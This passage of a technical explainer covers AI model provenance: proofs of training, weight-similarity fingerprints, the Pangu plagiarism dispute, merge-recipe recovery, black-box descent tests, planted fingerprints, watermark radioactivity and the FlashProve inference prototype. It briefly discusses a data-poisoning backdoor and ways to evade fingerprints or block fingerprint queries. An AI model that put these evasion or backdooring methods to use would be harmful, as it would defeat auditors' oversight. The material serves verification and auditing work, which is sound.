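*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports much shorter times: 16.8 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. At rank 16, 10,000 steps would take about three and a half days. The two systems were tested differently, so these figures don't show how much faster one is than the other. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes proofs of training as an area where researchers are still building prototypes.

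Liang and colleagues save time by having the maker prove only a finished model's loss on some test texts. The maker commits to the model before an auditor chooses the texts, so the maker can't adjust the model to suit them. By adding up measurements of the separate operations on synthetic inputs, the researchers estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof could support a claim that B is good at answering medical questions, but it wouldn't show how the maker trained B.

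### What a matching rebuild proves

If an auditor repeats the fine-tuning of B from published data and gets the same digest, the auditor knows that B's maker followed the recipe and that nobody used undisclosed examples or edited the weights afterwards. This is much stronger evidence than a signed statement from the maker. Repeating the fine-tuning would also expose a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's if the maker had left the poisoned examples out of the published data, because the digests would differ.

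If the published data include the poisoned examples, the rebuild reproduces the backdoor exactly. Rebuilding a model also doesn't require anyone to read its training data, and nobody could read all 400 billion tokens behind Open-1B. Publishing the data does let someone who notices B behaving strangely search for the cause, and retrain the model without the suspect examples to see if the behaviour disappears.

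A rebuild also won't reveal how the maker chose the recipe. The maker could train B with 100 different seeds, keep the version with some trait it wants, and publish only that version's seed. The recipe would be accurate, and every auditor would get a match. An outsider could make this harder by choosing the seed after the maker has committed to the data and settings.

### When the data are private

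B's maker may have trained it on patient records that can't be published. The maker could still let an auditor repeat the training under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor. It could also run the original training job in trusted hardware, which means relying on the chip's manufacturer. For a small adapter, a zero-knowledge proof may be practical if the claim is important enough to justify the computation.

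A maker that keeps its dataset private can at least publish a digest of it with the rest of the recipe. Outsiders can't check anything with the digest until they have the data. But if a court or regulator later demands the data, the digest will show whether the maker has altered it. An investigator could then repeat the training if the maker had also recorded the seed, software and hardware.

Keeping the data for one step private doesn't prevent outsiders from checking the other steps. If C's data and the recipes for C, M and Q are public, a well-equipped auditor can rebuild all three. Users then have to trust the maker only about the step from A to B.

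## Inferring descent from the weights

If C's maker has published neither a signed statement nor a recipe, an outsider can still compare C's weights with those of possible parents without the maker's help. This also works on models released before model signing was introduced. The comparison gives statistical evidence of descent, whose strength depends on how much the weights have changed since the two models diverged.

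### Why fine-tuning leaves traces

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so two models trained separately have unrelated values in any given position. Fine-tuning starts with the parent's weights and moves them slightly. The simplest test lists the weights of both models in the same order and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The cosine is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. HuRef, a 2024 method by Zeng and co-authors, includes this test. If the typical weight in A has size w, and fine-tuning moves it by s in a direction that has nothing to do with its value, then

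cos(A, B) ≈ 1 / √(1 + (s/w)²)

Suppose w is 0.02. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely shifts weights by more than 0.002, and a shift of that size gives a cosine of 0.995. After continued pre-training they saw shifts of 0.03, which give a cosine of 0.55. Two unrelated models would typically score about 0.001 on a sample of half a million weights, so even 0.55 is far above chance.

Measurements on real models fit this pattern. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, compared Llama 2 7B with several of its descendants. The last two columns show methods that compare how the models process text:

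| Descendant | Further training | Cosine of weights | REEF | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million tokens | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion tokens | 0.939 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion tokens | 0.530 | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion tokens | 0.505 | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Pruned to a smaller size, then retrained | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.994 |

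Pruning removes parts of a network. The pruned model descends from Llama 2, but it scores 0 because its smaller matrices no longer line up with the originals.

### Signals that survive larger changes

Three other signals also come straight from the weights:

- **Standard deviations.** A program measures how widely the weights in each layer's matrices are spread. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these values form a curve that further training changes little.
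- **Normalization weights.** Short lists of numbers rescale the values that pass between layers. They tend to stay stable during fine-tuning, and a program can read them in full because they are so small.
- **Singular values.** These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They stay the same under some rewritings of a model that leave its behaviour intact but ruin a weight-by-weight comparison.

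Activation fingerprints require running the models. REEF gives both models the same texts and records the numbers each network computes internally. These can't be compared directly if the networks have different sizes, so REEF makes a table for each model showing how similarly it represents each pair of texts. With 60 texts, both tables have 60 rows and 60 columns, regardless of network size. The score, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), is the cosine between the two tables after subtracting their row and column averages.

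AttnDiff applies the same score to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. It uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and measures how changing that word redirects attention. Analyzing a model of 7 billion weights with 60 pairs takes about five minutes on one GPU.

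The high scores in the table don't show how well these methods reject unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 36 descendants of Llama 2 7B and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff found every descendant but also flagged 8 unrelated models (81.8% precision). At 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed 8 descendants. The paper's summary describes scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones, but that gap doesn't hold across the whole test. REEF performed almost as well as AttnDiff overall.

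### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI used standard deviations to question the origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative versions ("experts") of some layers and uses only a few of them for each token. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had made Pangu by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which would mean copying an ordinary model's layers to create the experts and then training the result further.

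They looked at the query, key, value and output matrices in each layer's attention mechanism. For each type of matrix, they calculated the standard deviation in every layer, rescaled the curve to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and correlated Pangu's curve with Qwen's. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, which average 0.927.

In a comparison of twelve models, Yoon and colleagues found that most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so a correlation of 0.927 is unusually high. Unrelated models probably score well above zero because networks of similar design change in similar ways from their first layer to their last.

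Huawei denied the claim the day after the paper appeared. Its Noah's Ark Lab said that the model was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). HonestAGI had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's code. Huawei replied that it followed open-source licences and marked the code it reused (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). Reused code would explain the notice, and it isn't evidence that anyone copied weights.

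Critics on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations are not enough to establish similarity. The method does reduce each matrix of millions of weights to a single number. The result also depends on which models are used for comparison. Models within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9 against one another, so a shared developer and similar training methods may bring a pair close to Pangu's score. Twelve models are too few to show how often an unrelated pair would exceed 0.9. Yoon and colleagues calculated p-values, but these test whether a correlation is zero, and correlations between unrelated models generally aren't zero either.

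Other results in the paper support the accusation. The curves for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, also matched closely, whereas those of two Qwen models differed. The method detected the descent of a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one. However, the paper presents Pangu as evidence that the fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, which assumes the descent that Huawei denies.

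HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy remained. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu alleged that Huawei had built on other companies' models. Huawei declined to comment on the allegation, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*, and the writer did not answer a newspaper's questions. The score was a good reason to investigate, but the public evidence doesn't establish where Pangu came from.

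### modelDNA

Bin Adil and Aamir developed modelDNA partly because no neutral party had rerun the Pangu comparison. A user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, and the program compares it with a database of 37 base models:

1. The program reads the start of each weight file, which lists the tensors and their positions. It can then request small parts of the file instead of downloading everything.
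2. For each large tensor it selects 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, or 524,288 in all. A hash of a fixed seed, the tensor's role and its layer number determines the blocks, so the program reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape.
3. It calculates the four kinds of signal that come from the weights: cosines of the sampled weights, standard deviations, normalization weights and singular values.
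4. It compares these with the stored values for each base and turns the result into a probability of descent.

For a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about two minutes on an ordinary connection and reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. The stored fingerprint is 1.5 megabytes.

The program calculates the probability with a logistic formula,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄))

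where x₁ to x₄ are the average similarities for the four signals. Calibration means choosing the constants b and w₁ to w₄ so that the probabilities match known cases. Bin Adil and Aamir don't allow a negative w, so greater similarity can never lower the probability. If the program can't calculate a signal, it substitutes the average for unrelated models. This helps to avoid false accusations, but makes the program somewhat more likely to miss a real descendant.

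A probability of at least 0.90 counts as a match. For probabilities between 0.50 and 0.90, the program reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. It does not choose between two closely related bases if their probabilities are within 0.03 of each other.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose parents the publishing organizations had documented. They scored 13 of these against eight possible parents, and the program ranked the right parent first every time. It also produced no false matches among 107 "hard negatives", which were pairs of models from different families. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.660. (The report also says that no pair fell between 0.50 and 0.90, which can't be right if a wrong parent scored 0.660.)

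These results are good but don't establish a low error rate. Thirteen successes out of thirteen are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, and no errors in 107 pairs are compatible with a false-match rate of nearly 3%. Each scan compares a model with 37 bases, so even a 1% false-match rate would produce at least one false match in about 31% of scans of unrelated models, if the errors were independent.

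The program abstained on one of the two models left out of the scoring, a copy quantized in a format the program can't fully read, though it ranked the true parent first. It found no match for the other, SOLAR-10.7B, whose maker had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. The program found the right parent for a very light fine-tune but called the model a quantized copy, because the cosine was 0.9998.

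Bin Adil and Aamir are independent developers who published the report themselves and built the benchmark. They released their code and data, so others can repeat the calculations. However, 15 models may not represent the variety on a hub. The calibration used artificial pairs of models, and the developers advise users to rely on the rankings and verdicts more than on the exact probabilities.

In the example family, modelDNA could probably match C to A if A were in the database, which would fill part of the gap that C's maker left. Q is harder to classify. The program can read a common 4-bit format, and a copy of Mistral 7B in that format had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its parent. But rounding to 4 bits changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does, so the program can't determine whether a model like Q is a quantized copy, a fine-tune or both.

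### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Scanning M against base models would probably match it to A without revealing that M is a merge. modelDNA also has a second function that estimates what went into a merge when the user supplies a list of possible parents.

It works because most merging methods combine weights position by position. Let y be the sampled weights of M, and let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be those of A, B and C. If M is a weighted average, then

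y = α₀x₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂, with α₀ + α₁ + α₂ = 1

The same equation holds for the full models and for any sample, provided that the program takes the sample from the same positions in each. Replacing α₀ with 1 − α₁ − α₂ and moving x₀ to the left gives

y − x₀ = α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀)

The program now has to explain M's difference from A as a mixture of B's difference and C's difference. Suppose that each model has only two weights:

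| Model | Weights | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | (100, 100) | (0, 0) |
| B | (101, 100) | (1, 0) |
| C | (100, 101) | (0, 1) |
| M | (100.6, 100.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |

Only B changed the first weight and only C changed the second, so M's difference from A gives a share of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. A's share is 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.

Without the rule that the shares add up to 1, other answers fit equally well. For example, 2.01A − 0.4B − 0.6C also gives (100.6, 100.4), although it implies that the maker subtracted both fine-tunes. This example exaggerates the problem because it uses only two weights, while a real fingerprint has far more numbers than there are unknown shares. But the raw weights of related models are almost proportional to one another, with cosines of 0.99 or more, and Bin Adil and Aamir found that a regression on them returned noise. Subtracting the base removes what the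 models have in common, and the remaining differences usually point in nearly unrelated directions.

In a real merge the fit isn't exact, so the program finds the shares that leave the smallest squared error. Adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even when M isn't a merge. To test whether M is one, the program calculates the fraction of the best single parent's error that the mixture removes. This fraction is close to 1 for an exact merge, around 0.4 for a merge that was fine-tuned afterwards, and around 0.25 for an ordinary fine-tune of the same base. The program reports a merge only if the fraction is at least 0.30.

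Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on three models whose makers had published their recipes:

| Model | Published recipe | Shares found | Error removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | Two parents, with shares that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | 78% | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | 21.9% | Ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Made from Monarch-7B alone | 1.000 for Monarch-7B | About 0% | Single parent |

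NeuralPipe's maker used SLERP, which gives almost the same result as a straight average when the parents are this similar. When the program fitted each layer separately, the shares for the attention matrices followed the published curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a largest error of 0.048.

The program estimated every parent's share of Monarch-7B to within 0.011 but did not classify the model as a merge. Its maker had used a combination of DARE and TIES, and the random choices in DARE left too much variation unexplained for the model to reach the threshold. Two of the three parents also had very similar changes. Lowering the threshold to catch this merge would risk labelling ordinary fine-tunes as merges.

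The result also depends on which candidates the user lists. If the user listed only A and C for the example, the best fit for M would give C its correct share of 0.4 but assign B's 0.6 to A. Similarly, when Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch-7B off the list for AlphaMonarch-7B, the program gave a grandparent a share of 0.44, though it correctly did not report a merge. The test covered only three merges, and the method doesn't work on merges that stack layers into a deeper model.

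### Which model came first

The cosine between A and B is the same in either order, so it can't show which is the parent. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this by adding a third model, which they call a witness, from the same family.

C can serve as the witness for A and B. The change from A to B is (1, 0) and the change from A to C is (0, 1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The change from B to A is (−1, 0) and the change from B to C is (−1, 1), because going from B to C includes undoing B's fine-tuning. Their cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine, here A, is more likely to be the parent.

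The general rule needs two quantities. Let ρ be the cosine between the changes that produced B and C from A, and let λ be the size of B's change divided by that of C's. The cosine seen from the parent is ρ, and the cosine seen from the child is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The child's value is higher exactly when ρ is less than λ/2. The rule can therefore fail if the two fine-tunes changed the weights in similar directions, or if the witness changed much more than the child did. Such cases are uncommon. Across the language models in the study, the median ratio of ρ to λ was about 0.0008, far below the limit of 0.5.

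Li and colleagues tested 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child pairs, and averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the main directions of each change found the original base in all 16 families. The method also worked on weights rounded to 8 bits.

The correct answers came from model cards and repository descriptions on Hugging Face, so errors there could have affected the scores. Some "failures" involved supposedly separate fine-tunes with almost identical changes, so one may have been a copy of another.

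The method was less accurate at distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs, averaging 82.4% across the two types. It also requires another method to first establish that the models belong to one family.

Li and colleagues found that the method placed a merged model below the original base in 96% to 97% of cases with one witness and in 97.5% to 100% with all witnesses. The method doesn't identify the models that were merged or show that they came before the merged model.

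In the worked example, this can mislead a user who compares A and M using B as the witness. The changes from A to M and from A to B have a cosine of 0.83. M lies between B and C, and the changes from M to A and from M to B have a cosine of −0.20. The lower value makes M look like A's parent. An independent fine-tune of A would be a much better witness, but a user who doesn't know that M is a merge of B and C has no reason to exclude them as witnesses. When Li and colleagues tested whether the method could find the base in a set that included a merge, they left out the merge's parents.

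### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

Cisco's free toolkit tests whether two models share an origin but does not determine which came first. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes two stages. The toolkit first compares the models' configurations and, if that is inconclusive, calculates five signals from the weights. Three resemble modelDNA's: a direct comparison of sampled weights, normalization weights, and a profile of the layers from first to last. The other two use the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network.

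Cisco's database covers about 150 base models, four times as many as modelDNA's. When a signal is missing, Cisco's kit uses only the remaining ones, while modelDNA fills in a value typical of unrelated models.

On 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, the kit had a precision of 98.1% and found 94.6% of the related pairs, which corresponds to three missed relationships and one false match. Help Net Security attributes all four errors to extreme changes in architecture, such as training a much smaller model to imitate a larger one, though that would explain the misses better than the false match.

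The first stage reportedly classes models with identical architectures as related, which is puzzling because, according to the same article, a configuration file doesn't show whether anyone copied the weights. Still, the kit correctly distinguished Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent model with a similar design.

### Tests that give p-values

A similarity score has to be compared against a background of unrelated models, and Pangu's critics could dispute the choice of background. Statistical tests of independence can avoid this problem by generating the background from the models being tested.

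Zhu and co-authors, whom Li and colleagues cite, developed tests of this kind in 2025. One approach uses the fact that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. If two models started from independent random weights, shuffling the units in one of them should not systematically change its similarity to the other. If one descends from the other, their units still line up, and shuffling destroys the match. A tester shuffles the units m times, recalculates the similarity each time, and counts the k shuffled versions that score at least as high as the original. The p-value is

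p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

When none of 99 shuffles produces an equal or higher score, p is 0.01. If the models are independent and the assumptions hold, a result this extreme occurs at most 1% of the time.

Another approach looks for traces of the random starting weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports matching trained models to their own starting weights, with p-values below 0.01 at every checkpoint tested. Models with different starting weights gave p-values above 0.01, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. The models in one of these tests were trained on only about 10 billion tokens, compared with the 13 trillion that Huawei reported for Pangu.

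A p-value is not the probability that a model is original, and it doesn't show which model was derived from the other. A search across many models also needs a much stricter threshold than a single comparison. At a threshold of 0.01, comparing one independent model with all 150 bases in Cisco's database would produce 1.5 false alarms on average.

### Reconstructing whole family trees

Other methods try to infer the relations among many models at once. MoTHer (Horwitz et al., 2024) uses the distances between models' weights to decide which models to link. It then infers which model in each linked pair is the parent from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights include. Kurtosis tends to rise or fall steadily as training continues. The same group's Model Atlas method extends this approach to larger collections, with added assumptions about the shapes model families usually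 take.

Li and colleagues ran MoTHer on their own collection of language models. MoTHer correctly identified the parent in 74.4% of parent-child pairs but found the original base model in only 3 of the 16 families. Li and colleagues developed a competing method, though they tested both methods on the same models.

Merges are particularly hard to handle because a tree gives each model only one parent. In the example, M is closer to each of A, B and C than they are to one another. The shortest tree connecting all four therefore puts M in the middle, as if it were the common ancestor. Bin Adil and Aamir say that both MoTHer and the Model Atlas leave merges as an open problem. Neither these nor other analyses of weights can detect distillation (training on another model's outputs).

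Comparing every pair of models is also impractical, because the 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face form about 4.2 trillion pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir's family tree of 55 models needed 475 comparisons. Larger projects can first group models by architecture and compare only within each group, but they may miss descendants whose makers changed the architecture.

### Evasion and false accusations

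Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can alter the model's weights. Nasery and co-authors, whom Bin Adil and Aamir cite, defeated several fingerprints that others had believed robust. A "no match" result is therefore weak evidence of independent training when the maker had a motive to hide the parent.

Using several kinds of signal makes evasion harder, and a disagreement among them can be suspicious. Testers who run the model can also keep some test inputs secret. Zhang and colleagues found that an evader who knew some of the inputs could lower the score on those but hardly affected the score on new ones. They tested only one pair of models and a limited amount of retraining, so a more determined evader might do better.

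A false match can do more harm than a missed one, because it may lead to a lawsuit or a public accusation of theft. Bin Adil and Aamir consider it the worst error such a tool can make. A match is most likely to be false when few of the tested models are descendants. Suppose someone checks 10,000 models that their makers describe as original, and 100 of them descend from the base model. At the error rates in Cisco's benchmark, the check would flag about 95 of the descendants and 177 unrelated models, so nearly two-thirds of the matches would be false. The benchmark produced only one false match, too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but even a rate five times lower would produce about 35 false matches.

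Bin Adil and Aamir therefore describe every match as "statistically consistent with derivation" and show the scores of unrelated models beside it. Even a correct match doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the licence may allow the use or the two companies may have a private agreement.

An accused developer that kept its early checkpoints can offer them as evidence in its defense. If it trained the model from scratch, the first checkpoint should be close to random and should not resemble the alleged parent. An auditor could also rerun some of the training steps that followed.

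## Checking which model a hosted service runs

Many companies offer a model only as a hosted service, so outsiders can send it questions but can't compare its weights with those of other models. Composer 2's origin came out because Cursor's network traffic contained the base model's identifier, which a more careful company would have removed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out that clients have no guarantee that the intended model produced a response and can't feasibly rerun a large model themselves.

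If the developer of A suspects that a service runs a descendant of A, the service's answers may be enough to support the suspicion. A customer who pays for M needs stronger evidence that the service runs it, because A, B, C and Q all give similar answers. That evidence generally has to come from the provider.

### Comparing the next token

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test of descent that requires only the ability to send prompts. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still responds much like its parent. To test a service for descent from A, the tester does the following:

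1. Choose random short prompts that could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" is a bad choice, because nearly every model will add "be".
2. Send each prompt to the service, to A and to several control models, which resemble A in purpose but are unrelated to the service's model. Keep only the first token of each response.
3. Count the prompts on which the service and A gave the same token, and do the same for the service and each control.
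4. Check whether A's count exceeds every control's count by more than chance would explain.

The controls are needed because unrelated models often agree too, and no fixed percentage separates relatives from strangers.

Here is an example with invented counts for 1,000 prompts and four controls. The p-values come from a standard test for comparing two proportions. If A matches the service on a share μ_A of the T prompts, a control matches on a share μ_C, and μ is the average of the two, the test computes

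z = (μ_A − μ_C) / √(2μ(1 − μ)/T)

and a larger z gives a smaller p-value. (For simplicity, this treats the two counts as independent.)

| Model | Matches with the service | p-value for A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 350 | |
| Control 1 | 310 | 0.029 |
| Control 2 | 290 | 0.002 |
| Control 3 | 265 | Below 0.0001 |
| Control 4 | 240 | Below 0.0001 |

A's lead over all four controls is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But the tester made four comparisons, and the simplest correction divides the threshold by four, to 0.0125. A's lead over Control 1 is not significant at that threshold, so the result is inconclusive. With 4,000 prompts and the same percentages, the p-value for Control 1 would fall to about 0.00007, and the tester could conclude that the service's model is related to A.

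This correction is cautious, since the tester already requires A to beat every control. It matters more for someone who tries many possible parents.

The larger test takes 4,000 queries to the service and 20,000 to A and the controls, which the tester can run privately if their weights are public. Each query needs to return only one token. If the service picks randomly among likely tokens, the tester has to repeat each prompt and use the most common answer, which multiplies the number of queries.

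Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90% and 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion parameters, much smaller than the models behind most commercial services. A chat service may also add its own instructions to every prompt, which could change the first token for reasons unrelated to ancestry.

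The test can miss a descendant after heavy fine-tuning, and it can wrongly match two models that learned from similar data. Nikolić and colleagues mostly assumed that the service's owner wasn't trying to evade the test. An owner trying to evade it could reduce the matches by altering the outputs slightly. Like the cosine of two models' weights, the number of matches doesn't show which model came first.

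### Using the order of the training data

Critics of the test can always dispute the choice of controls, as they did in the Pangu case. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid controls altogether in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A palimpsest is a reused manuscript on which the earlier writing still shows through. Similarly, language models retain text from late in their training better than text from earlier.

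Suppose A's developer shuffled the training data before using it. A descendant of A should assign slightly higher probability to the examples used later in A's training than to the earlier ones. An unrelated model should not, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts, because the order was random. The developer therefore measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of a large number of the examples, and correlates it with their positions in A's training run.

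A weak correlation is enough if there are many examples. For n examples and an independent model, the rank correlation typically falls within about 1/√n of zero. With 100,000 examples, this range is about 0.003, so a correlation of 0.02 would have a p-value of around one in 10 billion.

The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The method requires a record of the training order, which usually only the base developer has. It also requires the suspect model's probabilities for given texts, which many services don't return. Estimating them from repeated answers takes far more queries.

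Kuditipudi and colleagues also considered a developer who can't query the model and has only some text it generated. One method looks for overlaps between this text and A's training examples, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. The other needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer must first repeat the last part of A's training (1%, for example) several times with the data in a different order. If A assigns the text a higher probability than these retrained versions do, the text probably came from A or a descendant. The second method is expensive for large models because even 1% of their training takes a lot of computation.

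### Planted fingerprints

A developer can make detection much easier by training a model, before release, to give a particular answer to a secret, meaningless question. If a service later gives that answer to the question, its model almost certainly descends from the released one. The trained response is technically a harmless backdoor.

Merging can destroy a planted fingerprint by diluting the changes that produce it. Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, designed a fingerprint to survive this. B's maker can't know which models somebody will merge with B, so the method uses the base model A as a stand-in for them:

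blend = A + α(B − A)

With α = 0.1, the blend keeps a tenth of what fine-tuning changed. A weight that is 0.5000 in A and 0.5010 in B becomes 0.5001 in the blend. The method first searches for a question that already pushes such a blend towards the chosen answer but doesn't have this effect on A. It then adjusts B's weights until the blend reliably gives the answer. The whole process takes less than 10 minutes.

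Yamabe and colleagues planted fingerprints in two descendants of Llama 2 7B, one specialised in mathematics and the other in chat. They merged these with a third model in various proportions and asked the merged models each secret question repeatedly. The mathematics model's fingerprint appeared in 93% of answers when that model contributed 10% of a simple merge. In every other three-model merge reported for this test, including those made with TIES, both fingerprints appeared every time. Two older methods almost completely failed once the fingerprinted model's share fell to 50% or below. Most of the new fingerprints also survived merges of up to seven models.

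B and C contribute 60% and 40% of M, so fingerprints planted in both would probably appear in M. The researchers report that their fingerprints also withstand fine-tuning, quantization and pruning better than earlier ones, which suggests Q would probably keep them too.

These results don't cover a service whose operator tries to evade the check. The secret questions look like gibberish, so the operator could block anything that resembles one. The operator can also learn to recognise a question once the owner has used it, so an owner should plant several. An owner could also cheat by searching for a strange question that happens to get a strange answer from someone else's model, then claiming to have planted it. Publishing a digest of each question and answer in a transparency log before the release would rule this out.

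### Detecting distillation

A student model distilled from a teacher's answers can respond like the teacher even if it has a different design and shares no weights with it. A match in a test like Nikolić and colleagues' might therefore mean that someone copied the weights, trained on the outputs, or merely used similar data. A chatbot calling itself by a competitor's name is also weak evidence, because it may have learned the name from conversations posted online.

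A planted fingerprint probably won't pass to the student, since nobody collecting training data would ask the teacher the secret question. The test based on training order might detect a trace of the teacher, but a student that wasn't trained on the teacher's training examples would probably retain very little of their order.

Watermarking is more promising. A watermark slightly biases a model's choice of tokens in a pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a weak version of this pattern. With access to that model's weights, they could detect the pattern with a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

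Such a result shows that the student learned from the teacher's text, but not how the student's maker got that text, which might have come from a public dataset that someone else assembled. To show that the maker collected it directly, the teacher's owner would need other evidence, such as records of accounts that sent an unusual number of queries.

### What a signed answer proves

A customer cannot use any of these tests to establish that M, rather than a closely related model, produced a particular answer. The simplest way for a provider to address this is to sign each answer together with the question, the time and the model's name.

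Signing adds almost no overhead and protects customers who buy access through a reseller. If the reseller edits the answer or substitutes a cheaper model, it can't produce the original provider's signature. The signature also prevents the provider from later denying what it claimed. But it doesn't show which weights produced the answer. A provider that runs Q can sign a statement naming M, and so can an intruder who takes over the provider's server.

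"Signing" sometimes means something stronger. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organization FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's commitment to build a prototype for "signing" outputs in a way that ties them to specific weights. The page also describes an approach that uses trusted hardware. If the code in that hardware loads only weights with M's digest and signs the answers itself, the signature links the answers to M for customers who trust the chip's manufacturer.

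### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. The proof keeps the weights secret and doesn't require trust in the provider or its hardware. Proofs of training serve a different purpose, which is to show how someone made a set of weights. *Frontier Red Team*, the page of the Anthropic group that built FlashProve, presents it as progress on zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

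*Sable* (2026), a paper on a competing system, lists FlashProve's main components. In simplified terms, they work together like this:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, with lookup tables for the more complicated functions, so that every calculation has exactly one correct result.
2. It encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, hashes the encoded weights in a tree like that of a transparency log, and publishes the result as a commitment.
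3. After answering a question, it encodes and commits to the intermediate results of the calculation.
4. A hash of these commitments selects positions for checking, so the provider can't choose them. The proof contains masked values from those positions and evidence that they fit the model's equations.
5. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer.

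Random checks can catch a single false value because the error-correcting code spreads it over much of the encoded data. If half of the encoded values were wrong, the chance that 100 random checks would all miss them would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta. It has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026):

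| Item | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Speed of proving on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Checking a proof, without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times, rising to 94 under the heaviest load |

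FlashProve is much faster than earlier methods. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods at the time as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison with an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second, so it would take about 9 seconds.

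It still takes far too many resources for routine use. A service with a million requests of this length per day would need about 108 H100 GPUs just to produce the proofs, which would total almost 19 terabytes a day. The 72-fold overhead is relative to processing prompts, which uses less GPU time per token than writing answers does, so the overhead relative to writing a long answer would probably be lower.

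The provider also has to repeat the preparation after 16 million requests, presumably because each proof uses up some of the protection for the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for production services, would avoid this limit by hiding the relevant values separately in each proof, but it would store about 32 bytes of encoded data per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for Maverick.

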